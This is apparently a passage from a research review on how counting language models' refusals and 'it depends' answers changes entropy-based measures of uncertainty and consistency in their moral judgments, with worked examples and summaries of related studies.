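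The case for exclusion therefore requires a content policy that is triggered by the subject of the question, regardless of the verdict. A policy against endorsing deception would not qualify, because it would block "not wrong" but allow "wrong". Scherrer and colleagues quote a refusal from Anthropic's claude-v1.3 that reads, "Your question prompts me to give an unethical answer." A refusal for this reason was probably triggered by one of the verdicts rather than by the topic.

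Several studies show that refusals are rarely missing completely at random. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested models as judges of other systems' output and found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them. It describes the missing verdicts as not missing at random. It also warns that a new wording can change whether a judge answers, so comparing two wordings using only the answered items may compare different sets of items.

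In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), the experimental condition affected a model's rate of missing answers in some of the four replications, but the last one showed no clear pattern. A researcher who finds that a model refuses at random in one study therefore can't assume that it will in later studies.

People's missing answers follow patterns too. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, found that demographics and attitudes predicted who skipped all six of its main questions. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically instead of dropping these respondents, but the results barely changed when they left these respondents out.

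This evidence shows that refusals depend on the model, the question or the wording, all of which a researcher can record. It does not settle whether they also depend on the verdict the model would have given, because nobody has observed that verdict.

### When the hardest questions drop out

Even if refusals on each question are unrelated to the verdict, exclusion can distort an average over many questions. Suppose a model has zero entropy on five easy questions, and its verdicts would split evenly between two options on five hard ones. Each hard question then has an entropy of 1 bit, and the average over all ten is 0.5 bits. If the model always refuses four of the hard questions, exclusion leaves six questions with a total of 1 bit, and the average falls to 0.167 bits. The model looks more decided because the excluded questions are ones on which its verdicts would have split.

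*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) suggests that refusals may gather on sensitive questions. It compared models with respondents to a European survey of values. The two questions that respondents most often left unanswered were about their position on a left-right scale (14.9%) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). At least one model refused each of these questions completely, so the main analysis excluded both. Two questions are limited evidence, though, and a model's verdicts on a sensitive question need not be divided.

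A low overall refusal rate can hide questions with few or no valid answers. In the study of moral vignettes in several languages, 1.29% of the 51,840 observations, or about 670, were refusals. These would hardly matter if they were spread evenly. But each model judged each ambiguous vignette 20 times per language, so the same number of refusals, if concentrated, could eliminate all 20 answers in 33 of those sets. A study that excludes refusals should therefore report how many valid answers each question received.

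Comparing two models only on questions that both answered is a partial remedy. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) does something similar in a study of how a stated political ideology affects a model's survey answers. Some models left more answers missing under some ideologies than others, so the paper repeats its comparison of liberal and conservative versions using only the combinations of question and profile for which both gave a usable answer. This stops one side from including harder questions than the other, but it also discards the hard questions for both.

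### Reporting a range

A more cautious researcher can calculate what every possible set of missing verdicts would imply. For the ten answers about the dying friend, the share of "wrong" lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the same limits that belief functions gave. As that share rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so the researcher can say only that the entropy of the ten verdicts is between those two values.

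Exclusion gives 0.650 bits and equal splitting gives 0.881 bits. Both fall inside this range because each rule is one guess about the missing verdicts. The own-category rule gives 1.361 bits, which is outside the range because that rule measures the spread over three categories.

In general, if $w$ of the $N$ answers are "wrong" and $m$ give no verdict, the share of "wrong" lies between $w/N$ and $(w+m)/N$. The highest possible entropy is 1 bit if one half lies within those limits and the missing verdicts can make the split exactly even. The lowest comes from the limit farther from one half. The range also removes the jump in MoralChoice, as the table shows for a model whose verdicts are all "wrong":

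| Non-verdict answers out of ten | Entropy under exclusion | Range of possible entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 to 0.469 bits |
| 2 | 0 bits | 0 to 0.722 bits |
| 4 | 0 bits | 0 to 0.971 bits |
| 9 | 0 bits | 0 to 1 bit |
| 10 | Undefined | 0 to 1 bit |

With either one valid answer or none, the entropy could now be anything. But the range widens quickly as verdicts go missing. One missing verdict in ten already allows for nearly half a bit, and once half the answers are missing, the range for this model is uninformative. The range also leaves out the ordinary error that comes from having just ten answers.

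Published worst-case ranges have the same strengths and drawbacks. *JudgeSense* reports them alongside its main estimates and notes that they are wide where refusals are common. *Framing the Narrative* reports a range of −0.045 to 1.146 for the effect of ideology on Claude Haiku 5.5 and concludes that the direction of the effect isn't guaranteed. Nearly all of the range is above zero, but the least favorable set of missing answers would reverse the effect.

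Election researchers have a way to narrow such ranges. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a poll that gave a single estimate of support for Donald Trump, 0.544, when non-respondents were assumed to be missing at random. The alternative is to start with no assumptions about non-respondents, then limit how far their preferences could differ from those of respondents. In the case of the dying friend, a researcher might assume that the share of "wrong" among the missing verdicts differs by at most 0.333 from the 0.833 among the verdicts given. The share among the missing verdicts would then be at least 0.5, so the overall share of "wrong" would be between 0.7 and 0.9, and the entropy between 0.469 and 0.881 bits.

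The limit needs supporting evidence. Pollsters can interview some non-respondents later or compare the poll with the election result. There is no equivalent of an election result for a model, but a researcher can ask it the refused question again in a format that requires a choice, and see how far the new verdicts differ from the ones it gave freely. Because forcing a choice may itself push the verdicts toward one side, it is safer to use them to set the width of the range than to fill in the missing answers.

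## How much the choice changes total uncertainty and its parts

When a study asks a question in several forms and the non-verdict rate changes with the form, the rule for counting non-verdicts affects both the total entropy and how it divides into within-form and between-form parts.

### One model, two question forms

Suppose a researcher asks a model two versions of the question about the lie to the dying friend, ten times each. The first version asks for a label, and the second allows a free-form answer.

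| | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" | Non-verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Form 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Under the own-category rule, the pooled answers have shares of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and a total entropy of 1.296 bits. The first form has an entropy of 0.469 bits and the second 1.296, so the within-form part is their average, 0.882 bits, and the between-form part is the remaining 0.413. The second form's answers split six to four under the splitting rule and three to one under the exclusion rule.

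| Rule | Total entropy | Within-form part | Between-form part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own category | 1.296 bits | 0.882 bits | 0.413 bits |
| Splitting, equal shares | 0.811 bits | 0.720 bits | 0.091 bits |
| Exclusion, forms weighted equally | 0.669 bits | 0.640 bits | 0.029 bits |

Total uncertainty is about twice as large under the own-category rule as under exclusion, but the between-form part is 14 times as large. A reader would conclude that the wording matters a great deal if they saw only the first row, and that it hardly matters if they saw only the last.

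The exclusion row weights both forms equally, although the second has only four verdicts. If every verdict is weighted equally instead, the three figures fall to 0.592, 0.567 and 0.025 bits. Scherrer and colleagues weight their question forms equally, but note that there is no natural distribution over forms and that a different choice can lead to different conclusions.

They count a model as uncertain if its within-form part exceeds 0.7 bits, and as inconsistent if its consistency score is below 0.6, which means a between-form part above 0.4 bits. By those standards, the model that gave the twenty answers is uncertain and inconsistent under the own-category rule, uncertain but consistent under splitting, and certain and consistent under exclusion. The thresholds apply to averages over hundreds of scenarios with two possible actions, so a single question can only illustrate the problem.

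### Whether the model answers, and what it answers

The own-category figures are larger because they combine two kinds of variation. Let $A$ record whether an answer contains a verdict, and let $V$ be the verdict if there is one. The category $Y$ determines $A$, so the chain rule for entropy gives

$$H(Y) = H(A) + H(Y \mid A) = h(q) + (1-q)\,H_V$$

This is the earlier formula for the own-category rule, where $q$ is the non-verdict rate and $H_V$ is the entropy of the verdicts alone. $H(Y \mid A)$ has the weight $1-q$ because non-verdict answers all share one category and add nothing to it. *UProp* (2025) uses the same kind of step-by-step expansion for AI agents that make a series of decisions. Here the two decisions are whether to give a verdict and which one to give.

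Mutual information obeys the same rule, so the between-form part also divides in two:

$$I(Y;W) = I(A;W) + (1-q)\,I(V;W \mid A=1)$$

The first term measures how much the question form $W$ reveals about whether the model gives a verdict. The second measures how much $W$ reveals about which verdict it gives, using only answers that contain one.

In the example, the overall non-verdict rate is 0.3, which gives $h(0.3) = 0.881$ bits. The rates in the two forms are 0 and 0.6, and their entropies average 0.485 bits, so the first term is $0.881 - 0.485 = 0.396$ bits. The second term is 0.7 times the 0.025 bits found when every verdict counted equally, or 0.017 bits. The two terms sum to the 0.413 bits in the table. About 96% of the between-form part therefore comes from the model giving fewer verdicts in the second form, and only 4% from a change in the verdicts.

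Publishing these two terms separately avoids most of the confusion. Wording can change whether the model takes a side or which side it takes, and a reader can't tell which happened from a single between-form figure of 0.413.

The first term can matter a lot. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) held 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, randomly varying the political views that the user revealed. Timoneda counts a reply that takes no position as a refusal, and criticises earlier work for recording only explicit refusals, which are rare. On abortion, Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else. Suppose half of the users were strongly conservative and Claude never took a position with the other half. Knowing the user's group would then provide 0.202 bits of information about whether Claude takes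 a position, even if it took the same position every time. Excluding refusals would discard all of that information.

### Limits on what splitting can do

For a single question form with two verdicts, splitting in equal shares never gives a lower entropy than exclusion. If $p$ is the share of "wrong" among the verdicts, splitting changes it to $(1-q)p + q/2$, and

$$h\!\left((1-q)p + \tfrac{q}{2}\right) \;\ge\; (1-q)\,h(p) + q \;\ge\; h(p)$$

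The first step holds because a mixture has at least as much entropy as its components have on average, and the non-verdict answers are split evenly, which gives their component an entropy of 1 bit. The second step holds because $h(p)$ cannot exceed 1 bit. The within-form part is an average over forms, so splitting can't lower it either, provided each form has the same weight under both rules.

The total over several forms is less predictable. Suppose the first form produces ten "wrong" answers and the second produces one "not wrong" and nine non-verdict answers. With equally weighted forms, exclusion gives an even split between the verdicts and a total of 1 bit. Splitting gives a pooled share of 0.725 for "wrong" and a total of 0.849 bits. Exclusion has the higher total because the second form's single verdict carries as much weight as the first form's ten. If every verdict counts equally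 instead, exclusion gives only 0.439 bits, less than splitting.

A different inequality applies to the between-form part: splitting in equal shares can never make it larger than it is under the own-category rule. Dividing a non-verdict answer equally has the same effect on the shares as tossing a fair coin, many times over, to assign it a verdict. The coin's result doesn't depend on the question form, so it cannot add information about the form. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds that processing a signal without further input cannot increase what it reveals about its source. If $V'$ is the verdict after splitting, then

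$$I(V';W) \le I(Y;W)$$

The main example easily satisfies this, with 0.091 bits against 0.413. Most of the reduction occurs because splitting counts a move from "wrong" to a non-verdict answer as half a move from "wrong" to "not wrong".

The inequality requires non-verdict answers to be divided the same way in every form. A follow-up question that forces a choice adds information, so it can break the inequality. For example, a model might give only non-verdict answers in both forms but, when pressed, say "wrong" after the first and "not wrong" after the second. The between-form part would then be 0 under the own-category rule and 1 bit after the follow-up. Coders can also break the inequality if they assign shares according to each answer's stated lean, because the non-verdict label doesn't record the lean.

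The data-processing inequality also means that merging categories can't increase the between-form part, so merging can hide a shift between forms but can't create one. For example, if a model always refuses in one form and always says "it depends" in the other, the between-form part is 1 bit when refusals and "it depends" answers are separate categories and 0 when they are merged.

### When exclusion magnifies a few verdicts

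Exclusion gave the smallest between-form part in the main example, but it can also give the largest. Suppose a model almost never gives a verdict:

| | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" | Non-verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Form 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

| Rule | Total entropy | Within-form part | Between-form part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own category | 0.569 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.100 bits |
| Splitting, equal shares | 1.000 bits | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
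| Exclusion | 1.000 bits | 0 bits | 1.000 bits |

Exclusion makes this model look perfectly certain within each form and completely dependent on the wording. Both forms have the same non-verdict rate, so the chain-rule term $I(A;W)$ is zero. The own-category rule multiplies the remaining 1 bit by the 10% of answers that contain a verdict, while exclusion omits that weight. When every verdict counts equally, the between-form part under exclusion can be up to $1/(1-q)$ times the own-category figure, which is ten times here.

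Two verdicts are also very little evidence. If the model chose each rare verdict with even odds regardless of the wording, the two would disagree half the time. Exclusion would then give a between-form part of 1 bit in half of such experiments and 0 in the other half, although the true value is 0. Splitting errs in the opposite direction, giving about 0.007 bits whether the wording always determines these rare verdicts or the two disagreed by chance.

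### Rankings that reverse

Differences in scale would do little harm if the three rules at least put models in the same order. They don't. Compare a model that gives ten non-verdict answers with one that answers "wrong" nine times and gives one non-verdict answer:

| Ten answers | Own category | Splitting | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten non-verdict | 0 bits | 1 bit | Undefined |
| Nine "wrong", one non-verdict | 0.469 bits | 0.286 bits | 0 bits |

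The model that never takes a side is more certain than the other under the own-category rule and less certain under splitting. Under exclusion, the researcher can't rank the two models without adding a default, such as the even split that MoralChoice uses when a question form has no valid answers.

The choice can also reverse which model has the larger between-form part. Suppose two models always answer "wrong" in the first form. In the second, Model 1 gives only non-verdict answers, while Model 2 answers "wrong" three times and "not wrong" seven times. Under the own-category rule, the between-form part is 1 bit for Model 1 and 0.493 bits for Model 2. Splitting lowers Model 1's to 0.311 bits and leaves Model 2's unchanged. The own-category ranking is more useful for checking whether a user's wording determines if they get a verdict at all, while the splitting ranking is more useful for finding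 wordings that make a model contradict itself.

### Errors from small samples

Entropy measured from a small sample is too low on average, and the size of the error depends on the counting rule. Suppose a model's true probabilities match the earlier ten-answer sample: 0.5 for "wrong", 0.1 for "not wrong" and 0.4 for a non-verdict answer. The table gives the average result over all possible samples of ten. The exclusion row omits samples with no verdict, which occur about once in 10,000.

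| Rule | True entropy | Average from ten answers | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own category | 1.361 bits | 1.199 bits | 0.162 bits |
| Splitting, equal shares | 0.881 bits | 0.842 bits | 0.039 bits |
| Exclusion | 0.650 bits | 0.497 bits | 0.153 bits |

The own-category rule has a large shortfall because it estimates three shares instead of two, and exclusion has one because it leaves only about six verdicts per sample. Splitting has the smallest shortfall because half-votes vary less from sample to sample than full votes. This stability doesn't make an equal division a more accurate description of the non-verdict answers.

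The between-form part has the opposite error. Even if the form has no effect, random differences between the samples look like an effect, and because mutual information can't be negative, they never cancel out. With $K$ categories, $M$ forms and $N$ answers per form, the average excess is roughly

$$\frac{(K-1)(M-1)}{2MN\ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

as long as no category is very rare. A third category therefore doubles it. With the six forms and ten answers per form that Scherrer and colleagues used for ambiguous scenarios, the excess is about 0.06 bits for two categories and 0.12 for three. With the five answers per form that they used for clear scenarios, it would be about 0.12 and 0.24, if the categories were common enough for the formula to apply.

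In the main example, chance alone would produce an excess of about 0.07 bits under the own-category rule, far less than the 0.413 measured. Under exclusion, with ten verdicts in one form and four in the other, chance alone would produce about 0.06 bits, so the measured 0.029 is no evidence that the wording affects the verdict.

Automatic clustering can make this error much worse. If a model gives twenty "it depends" answers, ten per form, and each names a different condition, an entailment program may put each answer in its own cluster. The total entropy is then 4.322 bits, of which 3.322 are within forms and 1 is between forms. That 1 bit can appear even if the model drew all twenty conditions from the same long list, whatever the form. McCabe and colleagues calculate that, under a simple model of how common different meanings are, a sample of ten will probably miss at least one meaning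 if there are more than four. Coding the answers into two or three fixed categories keeps the number of meanings below that limit.

Statistical corrections also need care, because they can produce impossible values. McCabe and colleagues test one that scales down the observed shares to make room for meanings the sample missed, then gives rare meanings extra weight. It raises the own-category entropy of the ten-answer sample from 1.361 to 1.569 bits, close to the maximum of 1.585. It raises the entropy of the six verdicts alone from 0.650 to 1.033 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for two verdicts. This happens because the correction treats the single "not wrong" as a sign of further, unseen verdicts, although the researcher already knows there are only two.

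If a Bayesian estimate of entropy treats the number of categories as known, the result depends on that number. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start with a prior belief about how a model's answers are distributed and update it with each answer. In the simplest version, the prior has the same effect as adding a few imaginary answers to every category. With one imaginary answer per category, ten identical verdicts have an estimated entropy of 0.363 bits if there are two categories and 0.680 bits if there are three, so adding a non-verdict category that no answer falls into nearly doubles the estimate.

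Ciosek and colleagues' full method learns the likely number of meanings from separate data and also uses the model's token probabilities. It detected factual errors as well as the usual method did, using 59% as many samples. In a moral study, the researcher sets the number of categories by choosing a counting rule, and should report that number and the prior with any Bayesian estimate.

### Dividing by the maximum

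Dividing entropy by its maximum, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva do, means dividing by 1 bit for two verdicts and by 1.585 bits once non-verdict answers have their own category. For the twenty answers in two forms, the scores become:

| Rule | Total | Within-form part | Between-form part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own category | 0.817 | 0.557 | 0.261 |
| Splitting, equal shares | 0.811 | 0.720 | 0.091 |
| Exclusion | 0.669 | 0.640 | 0.029 |

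The own-category and splitting rules now give almost equal totals, which is a coincidence of these numbers. The own-category rule has gone from having the largest within-form part of any rule to having the smallest.

A third category can also push a score designed for two outside its range. Scherrer and colleagues' consistency score is 1 minus the between-form part, and it can't fall below 0 for two actions. Suppose two of their six forms produced only "wrong", two only "not wrong" and two only non-verdict answers. The between-form part would be 1.585 bits and the consistency score −0.585. A researcher who adds the category should divide the between-form part by its new maximum before subtracting it from 1.

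*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* shows why even an entropy with a stated maximum should be reported with the number of non-verdict answers. It asked each of four models the same question six times and counted refusals as a third category. Average entropies were only about 0.015 to 0.030 bits (converted from the paper's units), probably partly because the prompt told the models not to be neutral.

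OpenAI's o3 reached 1.459 bits on one scenario, which matches six answers split three, two and one. All three categories must have occurred, so at least one answer was a refusal. Excluding refusals would lower the entropy to 0.971 bits if there was one refusal, 0.811 if there were two and 0.918 if there were three. The highest value for Claude Sonnet 4 and for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.918 bits, which matches a four-to-two split. All three rules give 0.918 if both groups were verdicts, but excluding refusals gives 0 if one group consisted of refusals. The published entropy therefore doesn't show whether a model contradicted itself or sometimes declined to answer.

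### Would variance avoid the problem?

Some researchers object to the entropy decomposition itself. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that neither of its two terms, nor their sum, is suitable for evaluating predictive uncertainty. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, use an alternative based on variance, which treats each possible answer separately. They apply it to uncertainty about a model's parameters, but the same arithmetic works for question forms. If $p_w$ is the share of "wrong" in form $w$ and $\bar p$ is the average over forms, then

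$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_W[p_w(1-p_w)] + \text{Var}_W(p_w)$$

The last term plays the role of the between-form part. In the main example, it makes up a similar proportion of the total under each rule as the entropy version does:

| Rule | Shares of "wrong" in the two forms | Between-form share of variance | Between-form share of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own category | 0.9 and 0.3 | 37.5% | 31.9% |
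| Splitting, equal shares | 0.9 and 0.6 | 12.0% | 11.3% |
| Exclusion | 0.9 and 0.75 | 3.9% | 4.3% |

Using variance therefore still requires choosing a counting rule, but it makes the own-category result easier to interpret because each category has its own figure. The variance between forms is 0.09 for "wrong", 0.09 for non-verdict answers and 0 for "not wrong", whose share is 0.1 in both forms. A reader can see that the second form replaced "wrong" answers with non-verdict answers and didn't produce more "not wrong" answers.

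### What published re-analyses can tell us

No published study appears to have recomputed a model's moral entropy under all three rules. The closest studies either measure something else or compare only different versions of the exclusion rule.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages, then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own two opposing sides. Differences involving the prompt's language accounted for 62% of the systematic variance, and differences involving the model for 12%. Of the 73,914 passages, 790 were refusals. The study repeated the analysis without them in two ways, dropping each affected combination of language and topic either only for the model that refused or for all 11 models. Language remained the dominant factor both times.

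This is good evidence that a small number of refusals didn't produce the main result. However, both versions exclude the affected combinations, so neither shows what would happen if refusals counted as an outcome. Only about 1% of the passages were refusals, and refusals may affect a variance analysis of political slant differently from how they affect entropy.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* shows another limit of comparing exclusions. Its refusal flag marked 4.30% of the main trials, mostly on the two veterinary dilemmas. But for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 118 of the 121 flagged replies discussed the dilemma and declined only to place it on a numerical scale. The paper notes that classifying these replies as refusals or as formatting failures doesn't affect its estimates, because it excludes both. Under an own-category rule that labels refusals and formatting failures separately,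 that classification would change the entropy.

*GYROval* comes closer by comparing dropped and filled-in replies, but the filling affected only 1.02% of its English replies. At such low rates, entropy is more sensitive to this choice than *GYROval*'s rankings are. If a model always gives the same verdict except for a non-verdict answer 1% of the time, its entropy is 0 bits under exclusion, 0.045 under splitting and 0.081 under the own-category rule. At a rate of 4.3%, the figures are 0, 0.150 and 0.256 bits. If a study's models otherwise have entropies of a few hundredths of a bit, most of the uncertainty it measures could therefore come from a few non-verdict answers.

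## What a refusal or an "it depends" says about the model

When a model gives no verdict on the lie to the dying friend, the question may have left out a fact that would settle the matter. The model may instead be undecided between "wrong" and "not wrong", or its developer may have trained it not to take sides. Each explanation supports a different rule for counting the answer. The wording doesn't show which explanation is right, since a model could write "it depends" in all three cases. Researchers learn more by changing the question, the model's confidence or its settings and checking whether the model then gives a verdict. They have run most such experiments on factual questions, however.

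### Adding the missing fact

Input clarification ensembling, the method that Hou and colleagues devised, can test whether a question is incomplete. The researcher adds several clarifications to the question one at a time, each of which fills the gap differently, and samples answers to each version. If $C$ is the clarification, the entropy of the pooled answers has a part between clarifications and a part within them, as it does for question forms:

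$$H(Y) = I(Y;C) + \mathbb{E}_C[H(Y \mid C)]$$

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times whether a lie to a friend was wrong, and each time it replies that it depends on what the friend wanted. The researcher adds "She asked for the truth" to the question and samples ten answers, then replaces that sentence with "She asked to be spared" and samples ten more.

| Added fact | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" | Entropy |
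|---|---|---|---|
| She asked for the truth | 10 | 0 | 0 bits |
| She asked to be spared | 0 | 10 | 0 bits |
| Both versions pooled | 10 | 10 | 1 bit |

The answers never vary once the prompt includes what the friend wanted, so the whole bit of entropy comes from differences between the clarifications. If the model had instead answered "wrong" nine times in ten to the first clarification and once in ten to the second, the total would still be 1 bit, but only 0.531 bits would come from differences between the clarifications. The other 0.469 bits would come from variation in the answers to each one.

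The total here describes the twenty clarified answers, not the original ten. If the clarified questions all get verdicts, the researcher doesn't have to decide how to count an "it depends". But the total depends on how the researcher weights the clarifications. If nine dying friends in ten would ask for the truth, weighting the versions to match lowers the total from 1 bit to 0.469. Splitting the original "it depends" answers equally would always give 1 bit, so it matches the clarified total only when the two situations are equally likely.

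Before settling on this method, Hou and colleagues tried something closer to the standard approach of comparing several models. They gave ChatGPT different sets of worked examples and treated ChatGPT with each set as a separate model. The term that should have measured ambiguity was barely higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones. Changing the question is therefore a more promising way to find out whether it is incomplete.

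*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that clarifying a question can separate ambiguity from ignorance. The researchers took ten answers per question from two older models and selected the questions with high entropy. A second model then classified the disagreement among the ten answers as due to ambiguity in the question, missing knowledge in the first model, or both. For example, when asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who took over that month. It had the facts but interpreted "in 1920" in different ways. Clarifying the questions greatly reduced the entropy where the second model had attributed the disagreement to ambiguity, but had little effect where it had attributed it to missing knowledge.

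Moral questions make this test harder to interpret, because a clarification can add a new reason as well as a missing detail. Adding "She asked for the truth, and because of the lie she lost the chance to see her son" might move a model to "wrong" even if it had been morally uncertain about the original question. A fall in entropy shows that the added fact affects the model's answers, but not that its absence caused the earlier "it depends". The evidence that it did is stronger if the model named that fact beforehand, and if adding irrelevant facts doesn't also lower the entropy.

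### Aleatoric to some, epistemic to others

Hou and colleagues use "aleatoric" for the part of the entropy that comes from differences between clarifications. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, use paraphrases instead of clarifications, and use "epistemic" for the part that comes from differences between paraphrases. Their paraphrases of "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" include "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They measure the spread of the answers by the variance of their embeddings rather than by entropy, but divide the total into the same two parts.

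Both labels can be right because clarifying a question changes its meaning, while paraphrasing it does not. Even a perfectly informed model should answer differently depending on whether the friend asked for the truth or asked to be spared it, so further training wouldn't remove that variation. But a model that understands a question should answer every paraphrase of it the same way, so variation between paraphrases is a fault in the model that better training could reduce. Cox and colleagues found that sampling across paraphrases made uncertainty scores better at predicting factual errors, which supports their view that sensitivity to wording is a weakness of the model.

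The two groups also disagree about the uncertainty that remains within a single version. Hou and colleagues treat it as roughly epistemic because they assume ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they accept that this departs from the usual definition. Cox and colleagues call it aleatoric. Either label could be wrong for a moral question. If a model's answers split evenly on a fully described dilemma, the model may lack some insight, or the dilemma may have no single best answer.

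A researcher can measure both kinds of variation by paraphrasing each clarified question. If $W$ is the wording, the total has three parts:

$$H(Y) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;W \mid C) + \mathbb{E}_{C,W}[H(Y \mid C,W)]$$

Suppose the model always answers "wrong" when the friend asked for the truth. When she asked to be spared, it always answers "not wrong" to "Was it wrong to lie to her?" and always "wrong" to "Was it wrong to deceive her?" If all four versions have equal weight, the total entropy is 0.811 bits. Of this, 0.311 bits come from differences between the clarifications, 0.5 from differences between the wordings, and none from variation within a version.

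Calling those 0.5 bits epistemic assumes that "lie" and "deceive" mean the same thing here. Someone could object that "deceive" sounds more blameworthy and so changes the question. This problem is much more common with moral questions than with questions about prime ministers, and it is a good reason to publish the exact wordings with the results.

### Can a model tell a flawed question from its own ignorance?

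An "it depends" implies that the difficulty lies in the question. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can distinguish this kind of difficulty from their own inability to answer, using more than 3,500 factual and mathematical questions. A model could answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, or reply "Model Uncertain" if the question was clear but too hard for it. "Model Uncertain" was the correct reply whenever the model failed a question that had an answer.

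The researchers scored each kind of recognition from 0 to 100, rewarding models for catching more cases and raising fewer false alarms. On the knowledge questions, all 18 models were better at recognizing flawed questions than at recognizing their own ignorance. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for flawed questions and 29.0 for its own ignorance, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 69.8 and 4.0. The pattern was less consistent in mathematics, where six of the 18 were better at recognizing their own limits. GPT-5 mini scored 60.2 for flawed problems and 89.5 for problems it couldn't solve.

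Training a model to reason at length sometimes made this worse. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solved slightly more of the mathematical problems than the ordinary version, but it scored 0 for recognizing its own limits, compared with 84.8 for the ordinary version. Ren and colleagues suggest that such models learn to treat every problem as solvable, and so attribute their failures to the question.

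Some "it depends" answers to moral questions may be the same kind of mistake, in which the model cites a missing fact because it can't weigh the considerations. Nobody can score this directly, because "Model Uncertain" is the correct label only when a question has a known answer. But a researcher can supply the missing fact. If the model then cites another, and another after that, the first one probably wasn't what prevented a verdict.

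Models also make the opposite mistake of answering incomplete questions. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 factual questions in three versions. The first version had one correct answer, the second accepted any of several, and the third left out a necessary detail. Given the incomplete version, three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters overwhelmingly chose one interpretation and answered it without asking what the question meant.

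A moral verdict can hide a missing fact in the same way. If a model's answers rest on an unstated assumption that the friend wanted the truth, it may answer "wrong" ten times out of ten and have an entropy of zero. Clarification would reveal the assumption, because the answers would change when the researcher added that the friend had asked to be spared. Questions that receive unanimous verdicts are therefore worth clarifying, as well as those that receive an "it depends".

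If the model settles on a verdict once it is given the fact that its "it depends" answer named, that answer was a sound reply to an incomplete question, and the own-category rule fits it best. The splitting rule would record the model as undecided between verdicts, even though it can choose one when it knows the circumstances, and the exclusion rule would discard a relevant answer.

### Does low confidence make a model abstain?

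*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models abstain because they are unsure. Its four-phase experiment used 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers.

| Phase | What the researchers did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Required one of the four answers and recorded the model's confidence in it | GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly |
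| 2 | Added a fifth option, to abstain | GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% |
| 3 | Raised or lowered confidence inside Gemma 3 27B, using 500 of the questions | Abstention ranged from 66.5% at the lowest setting to 7.0% at the highest |
| 4 | Told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated level | Both the stated level and the model's confidence predicted abstention |

In the first phase, the model's confidence was calculated from the probabilities it gave to the four answers, adjusted to match how often it was right. The model couldn't abstain in this phase, so the measure didn't depend on whether it chose to. In the second phase, GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain for every 10-point increase in that confidence. It abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or subject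 matter, but it left much of the variation in abstention unexplained.

The third phase tested whether changing Gemma's confidence changes how often it abstains. Kumaran and colleagues averaged Gemma's internal activity over 25 questions it had answered with high confidence and 25 it had answered with low confidence. They then added the difference between the two averages to Gemma's activity, or subtracted it, while Gemma answered new questions. They estimate that about two thirds of the effect on abstention came from changes in confidence, and about a quarter from changes in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

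This is strong evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but "confidence" may be too narrow a term. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the option to abstain. The difference between the sets therefore probably includes some general tendency to abstain, as well as low confidence in the answer.

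The result also depended on the model and the prompt. In the second phase, the researchers warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer. Llama 3.1 70B still abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. In the fourth phase, Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers tried twenty rewordings of the instructions and chose the most effective one.

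Moral questions raise a further difficulty. A model's confidence in a factual answer is an estimate of the chance that the answer is correct, which the researchers could check against an answer key. For a contested moral question, they could measure only how strongly a model favors one verdict. A model might still abstain when that preference falls below a threshold, since nothing about this mechanism is specific to facts. But the models in the kidney study seldom abstained when they could, so doubt about a moral choice may not reliably produce a non-verdict answer.

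A moral version of the first two phases would test this. The researcher would first require a verdict on each of several hundred dilemmas, then present the same dilemmas with "I can't say" as an option. If models abstain because they are undecided, they should choose that option mainly where their required verdicts were close to an even split. If they choose it just as often where those verdicts were unanimous, indecision is a poor explanation of the abstentions.

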